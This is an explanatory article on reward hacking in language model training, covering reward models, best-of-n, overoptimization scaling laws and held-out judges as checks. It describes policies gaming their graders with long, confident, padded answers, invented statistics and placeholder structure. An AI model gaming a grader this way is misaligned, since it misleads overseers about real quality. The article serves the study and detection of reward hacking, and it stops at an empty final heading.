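# Held-out judges, reward-model ensembles and early stopping as checks on reward hacking

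## Policies, reward models and the errors a policy can exploit

In language model training, reward hacking means raising an automatic grade by exploiting the grader's errors rather than writing better answers. The problem exists because nobody has a formula for a good answer. People can judge answers, but training needs far more judgments than they can affordably supply, so a model does most of the grading. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the price of one human preference judgment at about a dollar or more, and of one from a strong language model at under a cent. The grading model makes mistakes, and training reinforces whatever raises the grade, including exploiting those mistakes.

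The policy, a term from reinforcement learning, is the language model that developers are training or sampling from. A judge is any model that grades the policy's answers. The training judge is the one whose scores the optimization raises. Its score is called the proxy score because it stands in for a quality that nobody measures directly.

### From comparisons to a score

Human feedback usually arrives as comparisons. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected about 65,000 of them: labelers saw a Reddit post with two summaries and picked the better one. The researchers then trained a reward model on those picks. A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for an answer. The link between numbers and picks is the Bradley-Terry formula, where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the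 same prompt:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to shrink −log P for the answer the labeler chose. The loss is 0.13 if the model gave that answer a two-point lead and 2.13 if it gave the rejected answer the same lead, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and raw scores from two reward models are not directly comparable.

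The labels are noisy. In the summarization project, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. A reward model trained on these labels learns whatever patterns they contain, including ones that have little to do with quality.

A developer can also skip this training and prompt a language model to grade. Lambert reprints a well-known template that asks the model to compare two answers on criteria such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and to ignore their length, their order and the names of the assistants. The instructions about what to ignore seem to target known faults in such graders, but they may not remove them. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while machine-made preference data has low noise and high bias. Bias is the bigger worry for reward hacking because noise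 tends to cancel out over many comparisons, while a bias consistently favors the same kinds of answers, and a policy can learn to produce them.

Rubrics split the verdict into parts. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, written for one prompt, that a judge marks as met or not met. The instructions for generating them in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sort criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfall; in the version for science questions the weights run from 1 to 5, and pitfalls carry −1 or −2. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the marks into a score between 0 and 1:

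score = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) / (sum of all weights)

with every weight counted as positive. Suppose someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and the rubric gives 5 for stating a time limit, 3 for saying that the rice must cool quickly, and −2 for an invented statistic. An answer that states the limit, omits the cooling and invents nothing earns (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. If the judge reads "store it properly" as advice about cooling, the same answer earns 1.0. The rubric has made the judge's task more explicit, but a model still decides what counts as met.

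A program can sometimes grade mathematics and code by checking the final answer or running tests. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that such checks are narrow, because a correct guess with made-up reasoning passes as easily as a derived answer.

### Optimizing against the score

The simplest way to use a judge is best-of-n. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the judge scores them all, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. This does not change the policy's weights.

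Reinforcement learning changes the weights. In each round the policy answers a batch of prompts, the judge scores the answers, and the algorithm makes the answers with above-average scores more probable and the others less so. The next round starts from the altered policy. Many implementations subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the policy receives, for each answer,

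reward = proxy score − β × log(probability under the current policy / probability under the starting policy)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. They gave two reasons for it. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one style of answer, and it keeps the answers close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned to grade.

The average of that logarithm, over answers drawn from the current policy, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is zero while the two policies are identical. If every answer the current policy produces is three times as probable as it was at the start, the KL divergence is log 3, or about 1.1 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Lambert notes that calling it a "distance" is colloquial, since KL divergence lacks the formal properties of one. The divergence from the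 new policy to the old generally differs from the divergence from the old to the new.

Best-of-n also moves away from the starting policy, even though no weight changes, because high-scoring answers now appear more often. A short calculation gives the distance. Let u be the fraction of the policy's possible answers that score below a given answer. For a single random sample u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples its density is n × u^(n−1), since the other n − 1 samples must all land lower, and this density is also the factor by which best-of-n has made the answer more probable. The average of its logarithm is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). Under best-of-n the average of log u is −1/n, so

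KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With n = 16, the distance is 2.7726 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats. It grows slowly as n increases. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) reached about 6 nats with 1,000 samples per prompt and needed 60,000 to reach 10.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, although many papers use it as an equality. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. Drawing more samples can at most raise the better answer's probability from one half to nearly one, which is a distance of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula already gives 1.84 nats at n = 16, and it keeps growing with n. The calculation above breaks down here because it assumes that no two samples coincide. A policy almost never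 repeats a long answer word for word, so the formula is close to exact for long answers at moderate n, but it can be badly off for multiple-choice letters.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a given amount of optimization. Part of the policy's movement can be in directions that have no effect on the score. A KL figure is therefore useful for ordering checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) within one run, or for comparing runs of the same kind. It is a poor guide to whether a best-of-n policy or a trained one has been optimized harder against the judge.

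### A judge that overrates long, confident answers

An example with made-up numbers shows how this pressure leads a policy to regularly exploit a grader's error. A training judge scores answers to the earlier question about rice. It mostly recognizes good answers but scores long, confident ones too high. Systematically overrating one kind of answer is called a blind spot. The numbers below rate quality on a scale of ten.

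| Training step | Typical answer | Real quality | Judge's error | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 words, a hesitant time limit | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 100 | 90 words, adds the advice on cooling | 7 | +1 | 8 |
| 200 | 250 words, repetitive, all hesitation gone | 6 | +3 | 9 |
| 300 | 600 words, invented statistics stated as fact | 3 | +7 | 10 |

A policy can exploit a judge's errors without understanding the judge or intending to deceive it. At each training step, the policy's answers vary a little in length and tone. The longer, more assured ones score somewhat higher, so the algorithm makes them more probable, and the next batch is longer and more assured on average. Best-of-n sampling can exploit the same error without any training, since the draft the judge picks out of 16 will tend to be one of the longest.

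Reward hacking starts in the first 100 steps of this run. The proxy score rises by three points and quality by two, so one point of the gain comes from the judge's error, even though the answers improve. Overoptimization begins after step 100, when the proxy score keeps rising but the answers get worse. The two terms are often used interchangeably, but it helps to distinguish them: reward hacking refers to the source of a gain in score, while overoptimization refers to a stretch of training in which further gains no longer bring better answers. Wang and colleagues call true reward minus proxy reward the proxy gap, which falls from 0 to −7 in this example.

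Gao and colleagues describe one way a judge could come to favor long answers. Longer answers in the reward model's training data may really be better, so the model learns that longer is always better and applies the rule to lengths it has never seen. Preference datasets encourage this because, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer answers are systematically over-represented among the chosen ones. The 2020 summarization work measured the bias directly. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model tested scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Rubrics don't automatically prevent the problem. In those that Mahmoud and colleagues used, criteria that require something to be present carry 90.2% of the weight, and answers that meet more of them tend to be longer.

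Current reward models are more complicated than this example. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the leader of a standard benchmark. Using school mathematics problems, they compared how often each model ranked a correct answer above a wrong one when the correct answer was concise and when it was padded. An older model rewarded the padding. Several newer ones penalized it, apparently because their builders had curated the training data against a preference for length and overcorrected, so that a short wrong answer could now beat a long right one. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure", and putting such a phrase in front of a correct answer cut their accuracy by 22.6% on average. A developer who corrects for length bias may therefore introduce the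 opposite bias, and can easily leave a different one uncorrected.

### New prompts, a new judge and the truth

Testing on data that the model never saw in training does very little against reward hacking, although it is machine learning's standard precaution against misleading scores. Suppose the developer sets aside some questions and asks the policy from step 300 how long cooked pasta keeps. The policy writes another 600 confident words, and the training judge gives it another 10. Held-out prompts like this one show whether the policy has learned something general or memorized its training examples. This policy has learned a general way to get high scores from this judge.

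Lambert distinguishes overfitting from overoptimization in the same way. An overfitted model scores well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure, whereas an overoptimized model scores well on both by a measure that is wrong.

A held-out judge grades the policy's answers, but training never uses its scores. If length and tone don't affect its scores, the judge's score for the rice answers peaks at step 100 and then falls while the proxy score climbs. But if the judge learned from preference data with the same bias toward long answers, its score climbs too, and the developer is falsely reassured by a check that only seems independent.

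Mahmoud and colleagues held out both prompts and judges. In their medical experiments, the policy trained on 12,519 prompts with one language model as the training judge, and another 1,391 prompts were available for testing. A panel of three frontier models from different model families, which had no part in training, graded the test answers. The panel and the training judge graded the same answers against the same rubrics, and the researchers combined the marks with the same formula, so any gap between the two scores must come from the verdicts on individual criteria.

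Even a good held-out judge can be wrong, which distinguishes it from a true metric, the best available measure of what the developer wants. Human ratings can serve as a true metric, and so can an exact check where the task allows it. Mahmoud and colleagues treat their panel as "a stronger reference, not ground truth", although its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

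Experiments often treat one judge's scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues did this with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained other reward models on most of those labels to act as training judges. A judge whose scores are treated as the truth is a gold judge. It lets researchers get the "true" score of any answer with almost no effort, and so watch that score rise and then fall as optimization proceeds. However, the experiment doesn't measure any mismatch between the gold judge and what people actually want. The same model could be a gold judge in one study and a held-out judge in another, depending on whether the researchers treat its scores as the truth or as evidence about the truth.

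Three checks on reward hacking follow from these distinctions, and all of them depend on judges or metrics whose errors differ from the training judge's. The first is to grade the policy with a held-out judge during training and look for the point where the judge's score diverges from the proxy score. The second is to train against an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models, and to treat disagreement among them as a warning that an answer may be exploiting one model's errors. The third is early stopping, which tracks a true metric across checkpoints and keeps the checkpoint where it peaks.

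## Why the training score cannot reveal its own errors

A judge's scores can mislead even if its errors are random and favor no particular kind of answer. The answers it scores highest will still include a disproportionate number that it overrated, because an answer can reach the top by being good, by being overrated, or both. This is usually called the winner's curse, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to best-of-n and similar methods.

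### Errors that are pure chance

Write the proxy score S as quality Q plus an error Z. If quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the expected quality of answers that score s is

E[Q | S = s] = mean of Q + (s − mean of Q − mean of Z) × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(Z))

where Var, the variance, measures how widely something is spread. Gao and colleagues include a proof. Set both means to zero and make the variances equal, and the fraction is one half. A proxy score of 3 then predicts a quality of 1.5, and the other 1.5 is luck. If the errors have three times the variance of quality, the same score predicts only 0.75.

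In best-of-n sampling, the average error in the selected answer's score grows with the number of samples. If quality and judge error each have variance 1, the highest score among 16 samples averages 2.50, with 1.25 from quality and 1.25 from error. Among 1,000 samples it averages 4.58, again split equally, so the judge's error averages 2.29 in the selected answers even though it averages zero across all answers.

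A developer who sees only the scores can't tell how much to discount them for error. The right discount depends on how much of the variance in scores comes from quality and how much from error, and the scores show only the total. A variance of 2 could come from a perfect judge scoring answers whose quality varies that much, or from a judge whose errors account for half the variance. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs some measure of quality from outside the judge.

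However, the fraction in the formula is always positive, so a higher score always predicts higher quality, though the gain is smaller than the score suggests. If chance errors were the only problem, extra optimization might waste computing power but would never make the answers worse.

Training an agent to raise its reward-model score sometimes makes its actual performance worse. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives an early example from Atari games. Researchers froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its actual game score fell sharply. Independent, normally distributed noise in the reward model's scores can't produce this pattern.

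### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues traced this rise and fall using a gold model with 6 billion parameters. They trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters to imitate it. The policy in most runs was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained on human demonstrations. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher, so the labels had no noise.

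The researchers then optimized the policy against each of the smaller reward models, once with best-of-n and once with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and scored the results with the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one. The main PPO runs had no KL penalty. Adding one had much the same effect as stopping the run earlier.

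With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. One sample question is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a small reward model of 12 million parameters as the training judge. Out of 10 samples, the reward model gave its highest score to "A sponge", which has a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, the top answer was a rambling sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. The gold model clearly makes mistakes too, and scores on single questions are this irregular. The curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

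Gao and colleagues describe those averages with two formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Then

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

We get a and b by fitting the curve to the data separately for each method and reward model. Roughly, a is how fast quality improves at first, and b is how fast the improvement wears off. The researchers think the selection for noise described above explains why a is smaller than the slope of the proxy score. They attribute b mostly to answers that no longer resemble the reward model's training data.

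The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is slightly less satisfying because it has an infinite slope at d = 0 and probably doesn't hold for very small distances.

### Where the curves peak

A curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at

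d = a / (2b), with a gold score of a² / (4b)

With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats of KL divergence. This corresponds to about 147 samples by the formula from the previous section.

| Samples per prompt | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

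The top of the curve is quite flat. Sixteen samples get 90% of the available gain, and 1,000 samples lose only 5% of it, so a developer who misses the peak moderately doesn't lose much. The whole gain is gone at twice the peak's distance, but reaching that point in this example would take about 24 million samples.

For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b − b × log d, which gives a peak at

d = e^(a/b − 1), with a gold score of b × d

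With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36, where d = 2.72 (a KL divergence of 7.4 nats). These values of a and b are also illustrative, but Gao and colleagues did find that reinforcement learning needs more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak, and that its peak is higher.

A developer cannot use this to find the peak from the proxy score, because both a and b come from gold scores. The proxy score does not bend where quality starts to fall, and at larger distances it keeps rising roughly linearly with d. The researchers also tried to find a formula for the proxy score, with little success.

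Larger reward models did better. For best-of-n, *a* and *b* both changed smoothly as the reward model grew, with *b* getting smaller. For reinforcement learning, *a* hardly changed, and nearly all of the benefit came from a smaller *b*. More preference data also raised the gold scores and reduced the later decline, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but going over the same 2,000 four times didn't.

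Policy size mattered less than one might expect. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. The researchers tested only these two sizes, so the similarities may not hold for much larger policies.

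The same rise and fall appears without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization and related methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, making preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three such methods on Reddit summaries, using policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the gold judge. The share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the reference summaries rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so this isn't strong evidence for the formula's logarithmic term. In runs that allowed a lot of KL divergence, the policy was often at its best after only a quarter of the training data.

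### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues saw that more comparisons help, but they couldn't find a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons to train the judge and a KL divergence of at most K, the attainable gain in quality grows like

√min(log M, K)

Their argument treats the quality of each possible answer as a draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N such draws lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average. Two things limit N. First, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the developer knows nothing about any others. If a fraction p of the answers suits the prompt at hand, the developer can at best pick the top one out of about 2pM. Second, a policy that may move only K nats can't be more selective than picking the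 best of roughly e^K samples. Putting the two limits together gives

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

They also prove that a good choice of comparisons gets within a constant factor of this growth.

The ceiling rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. If M is 300,000 and p is 1%, again for illustration, then 2pM is 6,000, its logarithm is 8.7, and the gain can't exceed 4.17σ. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the ceiling by 12%, to 4.69σ. With the original data, moving the policy further than 8.7 nats would gain nothing, because the comparisons contain no information to guide it there.

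So the KL budget should grow in step with log(pM). Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the law gives the budget's growth rate but not a stopping point. Doubling the number of comparisons, M, justifies another 0.69 nats of KL. For best-of-n, where the KL divergence is close to log n − 1, this means doubling the number of samples.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, sampled 600 answers to each, and had the gold model compare the answers in pairs, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. With each reward model, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 samples per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

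For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. It still accounted for around 95% when noise changed a third of the labels. Log M fitted almost as well as √(log M), and for the smallest reward model the data can't distinguish the two. For the two larger reward models, √(log M) fitted significantly better in the noise-free tests.

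This is good evidence that returns to preference data diminish sharply. The advice about K has less support, because the experiment measured the height of the peak but didn't test whether a budget set by log(pM) would fall at the peak. The researchers also used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates reinforcement learning, without training any policies. They added comparisons by adding prompts, so the larger datasets were also more varied.

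### Errors that depend on quality

The law describes a ceiling on quality but doesn't explain why quality falls. In the proof, the judge scores each answer at its expected quality given the comparisons, and optimizing harder against such a judge never lowers expected quality. Limited data alone would therefore lead to a plateau. Quality can fall only if the judge's scores differ systematically from the expected quality given the comparisons.

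One possible explanation for the decline in the 2022 experiment is heavy-tailed error, meaning that enormous errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that with such errors a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy score while staying very close to the starting policy and being no better than it. They also prove that weakening the KL penalty keeps improving quality if error and quality are independent and both have light tails, meaning that extreme values die away quickly. They found that the scores of two open reward models were consistent with light tails. They conclude that the decline probably comes from errors that depend on quality, though they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the ones they could test.

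*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how errors in the score affect best-of-n. If the errors are independent of quality and normally distributed, drawing more samples never lowers quality. If their tails are somewhat fatter, quality levels off, and if they are heavy-tailed, quality eventually falls back to that of a random answer. If the errors vary most on bad answers, even normally distributed errors can make best-of-n worse than picking at random.

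We can check that last result with a small example. Suppose half of a policy's answers are sound, with a quality of 1, and half are bluffs, with a quality of −1. The judge's errors average zero on both kinds, but their standard deviation is 1 on sound answers and 2 on bluffs, because bluffs are harder to assess.

| Proxy score | Share of answers with this score that are sound | Expected quality |
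|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 79% | 0.58 |
| 4 | 34% | −0.33 |
| 6 | 0.3% | −0.99 |

To score 6, a sound answer needs an error of five standard deviations, while a bluff needs only three and a half. The judge is useful at moderate scores, but at very high scores nearly everything is a bluff that it has scored far too high. Optimization therefore improves the answers at first and then makes them worse, even though the judge isn't biased toward either kind. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues where quality fell this way, the judge still ranked answers with an accuracy of 0.83.

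Real declines may be less common than the 2022 curves suggest. Gui and colleagues reanalyzed public sets of answers whose correctness a program can check, with 32 answers per prompt, and found few declines, all in code generation. They also ran four reward models on 256 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems. None of the models showed a statistically clear decline when given the problem along with the answers. When one model was given only the answers, its accuracy on the harder problem set peaked at 4 samples and had fallen six percentage points by 256.

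These are fairly mild tests, since 256 samples correspond to only 4.5 nats, and a curve that is still rising there may turn later. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the familiar rise and fall for standard best-of-n. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds the effect in robot controllers too, which increasingly select candidates with overly optimistic predicted scores as the number of candidates grows. Still, it seems wrong to assume that every judge has a peak within reach. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* allows for four cases, all with a rising proxy score: quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start.

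### Accuracy on answers the policy no longer writes

The standard test of a reward model measures how often it prefers the better of two answers it never saw in training. Even high accuracy on this test may not rule out reward hacking.

If errors were pure chance, a developer could measure the reward model's accuracy once and use it to work out roughly how much to discount the score. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) derives the link for normally distributed quality and noise. When the two have equal variances, accuracy is 75% and a score of 3 predicts a quality of 1.5. At 90% accuracy, about 90% of a gain in score is real.

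Actual reward models don't follow this closely. Wen and colleagues trained ten of them on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each in turn as the gold judge for the other nine. Accuracy correlated with how well the optimized policy did, at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO (1 would be a perfect match in ranking). But reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. With one gold judge there was almost no overoptimization, while with another the gold score fell for nearly every training judge. Rafailov and colleagues found that, among policies of the same size, how accurately training had fitted the comparisons did not predict the quality of the policy's summaries.

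An accuracy test uses different answers from the ones optimization ends up with. Suppose one in 10,000 answers from the starting policy is worthless, but the judge scores it five points above the rest, which all get the same score. A test made up of pairs would include such an answer about once in 5,000 pairs, so this flaw would lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points. Best-of-n with 16 samples would rarely draw a worthless answer, but with 60,000 samples it would pick one 99.8% of the time.

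Reinforcement learning has the same effect. With a KL penalty of strength β, the policy that maximizes the penalized score multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β), up to a common factor. If β is 0.5, a five-point lead multiplies the odds of the worthless answer by e^10, or about 22,000, which raises its share of the policy's output from one in 10,000 to 69%. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) argues more generally that a reward model's errors should be weighted exponentially in this way, whereas ordinary accuracy weights all test answers equally.

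New prompts don't fix this if the answers to them still come from the starting policy. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even unlimited comparisons from the starting policy can leave a reward model wrong about a later policy's answers. If a reward model can't match human judgment everywhere, training makes it most accurate on the answers in its data, at the expense of accuracy elsewhere. More comparisons of the same kind don't remove that trade-off. Two reward models can also agree on all the answers in the data and disagree on a later policy's answers.

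Accuracy is still worth measuring. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested over 100 reward models and found that accuracy on their benchmark predicted results well for best-of-n, which stays fairly close to the starting policy, but less well for reinforcement learning. There, a reward model with a high score could give poor results if its base model came from a different family than the policy, so choosing the top-ranked model wasn't enough.

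A more direct remedy is to keep the reward model's training data up to date with the policy. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model partway through, giving more weight to comparisons whose answers have become more probable under the current policy. This needs no new labels, and it improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks, but it doesn't help with answers that never appeared in the comparisons.

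Those require someone to label the policy's newer answers. Gao and colleagues estimated the possible benefit by assuming that their reinforcement learning curve restarts with each new reward model. Splitting a run into k equal stages would then add b × d × log k to the final gold score. That would offset some of the decline that b describes but would not reduce the noise selection in a, which starts again with every new reward model.

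## How a held-out judge is used during training

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used an early version of the held-out-judge check in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained the policy on one model's scores and used the other model only to measure the result.

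A second reward model can cheaply grade every checkpoint (a copy of the policy saved during training). Bai and colleagues describe a more rigorous test, in which crowdworkers compare checkpoints from different points in training, but new human judgments are slow and expensive to collect.

The test covered policies with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. Scores from the reward model used for training and the second reward model always stayed close early in training and separated later, with the second model giving the lower score. In the main example, they separated after about 150,000 training samples. Larger reward models were more robust than small ones. The policies improved on both scores, so the gap was a sign of reward hacking but not yet of overoptimization.

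Bai and colleagues warned that the test isn't conclusive because the two reward models might fail in the same way. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues add that both models started from language models trained on the same text, so the gap between them may understate the problem. In more recent versions of the check, the held-out judge usually comes from a different company.

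### The procedure

1. **Choose a judge outside training.** It should be more accurate than the training judge and, as far as possible, make different mistakes. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained against OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini and held out Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.
2. **Fix a set of evaluation prompts that training doesn't use.** The same prompts serve at every checkpoint, so that a harder batch doesn't look like a worse policy. For medicine, Yang and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. For science they used 368 research questions, after dropping the ones that also appeared in their training data.
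3. **Grade the same answers with both judges at regular intervals.** Yang and colleagues did this every 20 training steps, with both judges marking the same rubrics.
4. **Plot the two scores against training steps and look for where they separate.** Rubric scores already share a scale. Raw scores from reward models don't, so Bai and colleagues subtracted from each model's scores its average on a fixed set of several thousand samples.

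Both judges need to be given the same answers. Bai and colleagues also compared their reward model's predictions with crowdworkers' choices, and the predictions greatly overestimated how much the policy had improved. However, the reward model had scored single replies to existing conversations, while the crowdworkers had held whole conversations with the policies. When the researchers used the reward model to score those conversations instead, a good part of the discrepancy disappeared, which showed that this part came from the difference in material rather than from reward hacking.

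In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used a held-out judge to choose a checkpoint. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write research plans, and a frozen copy of the starting model graded the plans against rubrics drawn from published papers. The frozen copy's scores kept rising, but scores from the held-out judge, Claude Sonnet 4, began to diverge from them at around step 120. The researchers kept the checkpoint from step 100.

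Both judges also listed which of seven general guidelines each part of a plan violated, so the researchers could plot the two judges' results separately for each guideline. The plans became more economical in cost and effort according to the training judge, but less so according to the held-out judge. Human experts later preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's 70% of the time overall, but only 36.4% of the time on feasibility. This weakness is consistent with the held-out judge's marks, and an overall score would have hidden it.

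### Reading the two curves

The held-out judge will have biases of its own. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias doesn't spoil the comparison. If we write a judge's average score as real quality plus that judge's average error, then between two checkpoints

change in held-out score = change in quality + change in the held-out judge's error

A constant error makes the last term zero. In the earlier example about cooked rice, real quality went from 5 to 7, then to 6 and 3. A held-out judge that scores every answer two points too high would give 7, 9, 8 and 5. These scores still peak at step 100 and fall afterwards. A constant error therefore can't explain a held-out score that falls while the proxy score rises.

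The argument also covers a judge that only says yes or no, provided its error rates stay fixed. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula for the share of answers such a judge passes. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it passes, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. Rearranged slightly, the formula is

pass rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true share correct

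The reported share is a linear function of the true share. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the reported share is 0.3 + 0.6 × the true share, so if the true share falls from 60% to 50%, the reported share falls from 66% to 60%. The reported change is smaller than the true change but in the same direction. The slope, 0.6 here, is positive for any judge that does better than chance.

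The size of the gap between the curves is harder to interpret, and Yang and colleagues deliberately don't rely on it. Suppose the line relating a judge's score to the true share correct has a slope of 0.8 for the training judge and 0.5 for the held-out judge. If the true share correct rises from 30% to 50%, their scores rise by 16 and 10 points, so the gap widens by 6 points without any reward hacking. A widening gap is therefore weak evidence of reward hacking while both scores are rising. It is more convincing if the curves coincide for a while before they separate, as Bai and colleagues' did, because a difference in slope would show from the start.

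None of this holds if the held-out judge's errors change as the policy changes. Suppose the policy learns to write more convincing wrong answers, and the judge's specificity drops from 0.7 to 0.5. The true share correct falls from 60% to 50% as before, but the reported share rises from 66% to 70%, so the developer thinks the policy is improving.

A held-out judge's score can also fall when the quality of the answers hasn't. Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models give padded answers lower scores. If one of these were the held-out judge, its score could fall just because the answers got longer.

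There is good evidence that a judge's error rates depend on whose answers it grades. Fiedler had two language models judge two other models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions, and measured each judge by the slope in the formula above, which is 0 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect judge. In mathematics, Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 0.64 on one model's answers and 0.67 on the other's, but in biology it scored 0.18 and 0.53. The answers came from two different models rather than two checkpoints of one policy, but training that changes a policy's style and typical mistakes could plausibly have a similar effect.

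A developer can estimate the judge's error rates from a sample of answers that people have also graded, then solve the formula for the true share. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this, with an error margin that reflects the number of answers graded by the judge and the number graded by people. Fiedler's results suggest collecting human grades separately for each model being compared. Otherwise the correction can itself reverse the comparison, and he found a case where it confidently ranked the worse model higher. For a training run, this would mean having people grade answers from both an early and a late checkpoint.

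Yang and colleagues looked for other signs that the policy, rather than the held-out judge, had changed for the worse. Late in ordinary training, the policy's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. This makes reward hacking the more likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out that the judge drifted.

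### A test with a planted bias

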